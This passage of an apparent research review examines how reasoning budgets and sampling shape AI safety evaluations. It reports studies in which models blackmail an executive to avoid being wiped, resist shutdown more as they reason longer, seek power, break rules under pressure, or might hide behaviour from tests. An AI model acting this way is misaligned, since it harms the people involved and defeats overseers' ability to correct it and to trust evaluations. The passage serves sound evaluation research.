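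In 19 percent of the scenarios selected for the main analysis, the model took the action it had judged wrong. Reblitz-Richardson selected those scenarios using the model's own choices, so 19 percent is not its rate across all scenarios. Part of the mismatch may come from a difference in computing budget, because the model reasoned in writing before judging but had to choose its action by giving a single letter. In matched scenarios without the pressure, it still took the action it had judged wrong 10 percent of the time.

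Reblitz-Richardson then let models write up to 512 tokens about what was at stake before they acted. For comparison, the models restated the situation without evaluating it, under the same limit. Both conditions ended with a forced choice. Reasoning about the stakes lowered the probability of the wrong action by 35 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 8 points for OLMo-3. In OLMo-3, just naming the relevant moral rule produced about a third of the effect.

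Llama-3.1 finished its reasoning within the limit in 90 percent of runs, but OLMo-3 did so in 8 percent. The models faced different scenarios, so the results do not show whether finishing made the difference. When OLMo-3 had 2,048 tokens instead of 512, its choice changed in 4 of 16 scenarios, and the changes went in both directions. Sixteen scenarios are too few to estimate how often truncation changes a choice.

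Reasoning also reduced wrong actions by about the same proportion when there was no pressure. It may therefore mainly move choices towards the stated rule, whether or not the model is under pressure to break it.

### When following the rule does harm

Reblitz-Richardson used 264 scenarios, written by Claude and GPT models, to separate following a rule from avoiding harm. In each scenario, someone who is absent is about to suffer a loss, and preventing it without approval would break a rule. The model can follow the rule and let the loss happen, openly break the rule to prevent it, or contact the person who gives approval, which follows the rule but comes too late to help.

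GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to protect the absent person in 140 of 258 scenarios when it answered without reasoning, but in 65 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, 42 choices switched directly from breaking the rule to following it, and two switched the other way. Reasoning also moved OLMo-3 towards following the rule, while Llama-3.1 mostly moved towards contacting the approver.

Whether this counts as better alignment depends on what the designers want. Some designers would want an AI system never to bypass an approval step, even for a good reason. Reblitz-Richardson chose to break the rule in nine of the ten spot-checked scenarios.

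Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, are more pessimistic about reasoning. In 4,941 scenarios, they found that models often wrote dialogue that departed from their stated values, even when the models reasoned explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue worked better than trying to improve the reasoning. Their test used free text instead of a fixed list of actions and had no comparison task of equal length, which may explain part of the disagreement with Reblitz-Richardson.

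### Which steps lead to blackmail

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to investigate which steps in a chain of thought affect the choice, something that comparing different amounts of reasoning does not show. In their scenario, a company's AI system reads emails revealing that an executive will wipe it at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. They took 20 chains ending in blackmail from each of four open models and generated 100 continuations from each sentence.

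Deleting a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model can write the same thing later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the chain no longer contained the idea, then compared the outcomes with those of chains that did.

Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were easy to remove and had almost no effect. The outcomes with and without them differed by a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. If a model blackmailed the executive half the time, a divergence of 0.003 would mean a change of about 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as to email the executive and threaten to expose the affair, were harder to remove and had a larger effect.

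Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Sentences written by people or taken from other chains had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

This is evidence of path dependence, because changing one plausible step could change what the model did. But the researchers chose chains that ended in blackmail, so the results do not show how often the models resort to it or which steps usually lead them away from it. The experiment also did not vary the token limit or the order in which the models considered their options. The finding about self-preservation concerns only what the models wrote, and Macar and colleagues say it is not definitive evidence about whether self-preservation plays a role inside the models.

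### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If early steps can change a model's choice, some of its failures will differ from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is inconsistent in this way. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much individual runs differ from that average. Incoherence here means the variance divided by the total error.

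Suppose a question has one right answer, scored 0, and one wrong answer, scored 1. A model that is wrong with probability p has an average score of p. Its squared bias is p² and its variance is p(1 − p), which add up to p, so its incoherence is 1 − p. A model that is always wrong has an incoherence of 0, while one that is wrong 10 percent of the time has an incoherence of 0.9. (The main analysis of multiple-choice questions used a version based on KL divergence, but other versions gave similar results.)

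The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software problems, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They usually sampled at least 30 answers per question. The models were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer.

Harder questions generally prompt longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer half of the answers were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a sign of inconsistency without being its cause.

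Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more incoherent, but this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world often can't do this because it can't undo its first attempt and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, disputes this in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He argues that larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones in most experiments, and that the results do not justify predictions about superintelligence. He adds that a system with tiny errors could count as highly incoherent and still be very capable of pursuing harmful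 goals. In the two-answer example, reducing the error rate from 50 to 10 percent raises incoherence from 0.5 to 0.9.

In the comments on that post, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. They revised the accompanying blog post but defended the central result about longer tasks. They also argued that harmful behaviour would be less dangerous if it varied between runs, because the system would be less likely to pursue the same harmful goal over time.

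*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about reasoning length. A long argument may make more answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the questions themselves would make long chains vary more, whichever model was answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the result but argues that incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

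### Does this make a system's values unreliable?

A system's stated values rarely determine every choice. When several plans are acceptable, search order can act as an unstated preference, as it did for the chemical plant. Two assistants with the same instructions might act differently because they considered plans in different orders.

A successor model with the same values and a larger computing budget might also reach different conclusions. If the score it uses to rank plans doesn't account for some kind of harm, a larger search is more likely to find a harmful plan that scores highly, just as drawing more samples makes best-of-n more likely to choose a rare answer whose score is too high.

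One reply is that search order and computing budget mostly change decisions that were already close. Results from Madur and from van Nuenen and Sachdeva support this. If a system is almost indifferent between two options, its values give it little reason to object to either.

But close decisions can still matter to the people they affect, and a consistent bias in them is still discrimination. Macar and colleagues also studied Qwen3-8B's decisions about whether to interview job applicants, using eight prompts on which its answers varied. Changing the name on a résumé from one typical of a white man to one typical of a Black woman changed which remarks the model wrote as it reasoned. On average, these differences statistically accounted for about 78 percent of the name's effect on the model's decisions.

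Small effects also add up when a system makes many decisions. Suppose a change in search order doubles the odds of some action. A probability of 50 percent would rise to 67 percent. The probability of a harmful action that started at 0.1 percent would rise only to about 0.2 percent, but over a million decisions that means about 1,000 more harmful actions.

Another reply is that more reasoning usually moves choices in the intended direction. The honesty experiments and most of the results on acting under pressure support this, and a developer can often reduce truncation by letting the model finish. But there are exceptions. In Gema and colleagues' inverse scaling experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 became less willing to accept being switched off as it reasoned more. GPT-OSS-20B became less likely to protect an absent person when doing so conflicted with a rule.

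The evidence that reasoning helps also comes mainly from models choosing between options the researchers supplied. Madur, Yuan and colleagues, and Reblitz-Richardson all used fixed lists of two to four options or verdicts. With a fixed list, a larger budget gives a model more time to compare the options but cannot uncover a harmful plan that no one had thought of. An agent that devises its own plans could find one, so these results are only weak evidence about what such an agent would do with a larger budget.

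## What a safety test at one budget shows about another

The people who test AI systems are bounded reasoners too. They try some prompts, a set number of times each, with a particular reasoning setting and token limit. If they find no harmful behaviour and call the system safe, they are treating their failure to find harm as showing that there is none, like the permissive access checker that approved any change it could not prove harmful.

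### A change that reasoning kept out of the answers

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University showed how much the reasoning setting can matter. Kaplan further trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly. In the main experiments, each training set contained 6,000 medical questions. Some of the answers were subtly harmful, and the rest were correct.

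He then tested the models on other subjects. The main test had 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would take more resources, access or influence than its task needed. Another language model judged the replies, and only those that clearly declined counted as aligned. The table shows how far the share of aligned answers fell, in percentage points, compared with a version of the same model that was given only correct advice.

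| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers showed no detectable shift until 90 percent of the training answers were harmful. An evaluator who used only that setting might have concluded that the model resists harmful training. With reasoning off, the same model shifted steadily as the share of harmful answers rose, although the change at 25 percent was small enough to be chance. The difference also appeared on new medical questions, where the model trained on 75 percent harmful answers gave harmful advice 2 percent of the time with reasoning on and 42 percent with it off.

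Kaplan also measured the models' internal activity along a direction associated with power-seeking. When 75 percent of the training data was harmful, Qwen's measurement was 71 percent of the way from that of the correct-advice version to that of the fully harmful one. But training on correct advice alone shifted the measurement by about twice the amount that harmful content added, so a shift is not by itself a sign of harm.

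### How much reasoning it took

In a further experiment, Kaplan stopped Qwen's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and made it answer.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | Aligned answers, no harmful training | Drop at 75% harmful | Drop at 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 20.9 | 39.8 |
| 256 | 94% | 4.7 | 20.4 |
| 1,024 | 95% | 1.7 | 15.6 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 4.4 | 16.9 |

At the 75 percent harmful level, allowing 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four-fifths of the drop, even though the model usually hit that limit before it finished.

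Reasoning also raised the share of aligned answers from 84 to 97 percent in the model that had seen no harmful advice, which leaves less room for the versions to differ. Kaplan argues that this can explain only part of the effect. However, measuring the drop in percentage points may exaggerate how much reasoning undid the harmful training. With no reasoning, the 75 percent version gave unaligned answers 36.5 percent of the time and the correct-advice version 15.6 percent. With 4,096 tokens of reasoning, the figures were 7.7 and 3.3 percent. The harmful training multiplied the rate of unaligned answers by about 2.3 in both cases. The ratio was lower at the two budgets in between, and it is uncertain when unaligned answers are so rare.

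To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Kaplan replaced it with 256 tokens of meaningless text, either dots or one repeated sentence. At 75 percent harmful, the drop was 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with either kind of filler and 5 with the model's own reasoning. The content therefore seems to matter. The filler may have helped too, but chance could explain three of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning.

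One possible explanation is that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning allows the model's original safety training to take effect again. Training on the same answers with reasoning included would help distinguish between these explanations. Misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in less than 2 percent of replies, so the model did not seem to be reaching bad conclusions and then hiding them.

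Other studies differ on how much reasoning a safe answer needs. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a model's decision to refuse or comply is largely set when its reasoning begins, and that later reasoning often has little influence. But *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose the model had to piece together from a long text, and found that the share of safe responses rose from 27 percent at low reasoning effort to 65 percent at medium and 80 percent at high. A model may need much more reasoning to notice a hidden harmful purpose than to refuse an openly harmful request.

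### Limits of the experiment

Kaplan tested two small models and deliberately caused the change, mostly with medical advice. Most versions came from a single training run. With reasoning on, he compared versions running on different servers, which could shift results by up to 3 points. The questions looked like test questions, so the study cannot show what would happen with a model that recognises tests and deliberately hides its behaviour. It is not yet known whether reasoning masks such changes as fully in larger models.

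The result of a safety test also depends on how it handles unfinished answers. In the main experiments, when Qwen used all 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. This favours short chains of thought, and there were signs that the longest ones contained more of the shift. In another experiment, he put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt of the unmodified model. It left 55 of 790 questions unanswered, compared with none when the exchanges gave correct advice. Its finished answers barely changed, so an evaluator who counted only those would have reported no effect.

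### Behaviour rarer than the sample

A test can use the right settings and still miss a rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 1 in 10,000 requests, and an evaluator draws 300 replies. The chance that none of them is harmful is 0.9999^300, or 97 percent. If the model then answers a million requests a day, it will give about 100 harmful replies daily.

Finding no harmful replies among 300 is good evidence only against rates above about 1 percent, because a model with a 1 percent rate would pass the test 5 percent of the time. The evaluator would need about 30,000 replies to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the 1-in-10,000 behaviour at least once.

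Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most probable token at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 18 percent. More samples can also change which model looks safer. Qwen2.5-7B looked no safer than Llama-3.1-8B in the single-answer test, but with 10,000 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to more of the requests.

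Errors by the automatic judge may account for some of the increase. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless answers. An evaluator who searches for the worst answer also relies on the judge's flawed scores to choose it.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computing, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them. Each counts as a thousandth of an answer, which gives an estimate of 0.05 in 500, or 1 in 10,000. In their tests, the method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.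 It requires access to the model's internals, and the estimate applies only to the exact wording of the request, since even an innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

### Forecasting from a small test

Developers also need to know how a model will answer requests they have not tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each request in a small test, then used the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest in a much larger set.

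The forecast assumes that −ln p, where p is the highest probability of a harmful answer among n requests, shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 10^−8 and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. Then −ln p has halved, so the forecast is 10^−2 for 10,000 requests and 10^−1 for 100,000. The trend indicates a risk at larger n, even though the small test would almost certainly have produced no harmful answer.

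When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast how often different developer instructions would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler method.

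The method assumes that future requests resemble those in the test. People trying to misuse a model will adapt their requests to its answers, which breaks this assumption. A forecast for more requests also doesn't cover a change in the reasoning setting. If Kaplan's 75 percent version were tested only with reasoning on, extrapolating to a million more requests with reasoning on would not predict its answers with reasoning off.

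### Capability scores rise with the budget

Evaluators also test what a system can do, such as break into a computer network. In these tests, a small budget tends to make a system look less dangerous than it is, whereas in Kaplan's experiment a larger reasoning budget made the model look safer. So no single budget is the cautious choice for both kinds of test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the evaluation company Irregular tested this on hacking tasks in March 2026. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A 50-million-token run cost about $10 on average, but a reliable estimate requires many runs.

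A token limit hurts performance on the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. AISI also measured time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. At 80 percent reliability on hacking tasks, the leading models' horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made progress over the past year look about 60 percent faster, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

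How much a larger computing budget helps a model depends on the test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI larger budgets than evaluators typically use. The table shows the average gains.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
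| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software tests partly reflect their large starting budgets. AISI reports a gain of about 25 percent on them when the budget rises from 1 million tokens to 10 million. The medical test's score, by contrast, hardly changed even when the budget grew more than 600-fold.

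The scores also depended on which submissions counted. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit many answers and counted a task as solved if any of them was right, even when the model received no feedback. This measures whether a model can find the right answer, but not whether it would select that answer as its final one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most of the tests. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

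Test results are very different when a model can't write out its reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the time horizon without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year, with GPT-5.5 reaching about three minutes at 50 percent reliability. With reasoning and 50 million tokens per task, the leading models in AISI's hacking tests reached 14 hours, even at 80 percent reliability. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a test without reasoning is clearly a poor guide to what a model can do with it.

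Sometimes a test's tasks are too easy to show what a larger budget would add. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in one AISI hacking test with only 2.5 million tokens each. With no token limit, their success rates would have been too high to estimate a time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an independent evaluator, also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. AISI has since built harder tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two models, with their safeguards against hacking turned off, broke into its most difficult simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

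### What a report should state

A reader can judge a test result only if the report describes the search that produced it. AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. McFadyen and colleagues recommend showing scores across a range of budgets and stating how many attempts the model had and what feedback it received. Reports should also give the number of tokens the model used, which in Kraishan's tests often differed greatly from the limit.

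For example, evaluators might run 300 prompts 20 times each with reasoning on, and again with reasoning off. They would report harmful replies in 3 of 6,000 attempts with reasoning on and 41 of 6,000 with it off, not just that the model passed. They would also report that the model used 2,100 reasoning tokens on average, that 60 attempts ended without an answer, and that any harmful reply counted as a failure for that prompt. They would include the range of results across reruns and across different orders of the answer options.

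A paired rerun can help evaluators tell whether an update has changed a model or the results differ by chance. They give both versions the same prompts, with the same settings, and compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose the old version fails 20 of 200 prompts and the new one fails 32. If these were two separate samples, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. But if both versions fail 18 of the same prompts, the new version fixes 2 failures and adds 14. If the update had changed nothing, each of those 16 differences would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur about 0.4 percent of the time.

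Running the old version twice shows how much results vary when nothing has changed. In Kaplan's study, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 3 points on the self-interest test. Halving the smallest change a comparison can detect takes four times as many questions. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. Rewordings of one question don't count as independent, because a model tends to answer them alike.

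The evaluators should repeat the comparison at each reasoning setting that users can choose and with the answer options in different orders. For Kaplan's 75 percent version, the paired comparison with reasoning on showed that any change on the self-interest test was within about 3 points. This was correct for that setting, but the change with reasoning off was about ten times that limit.
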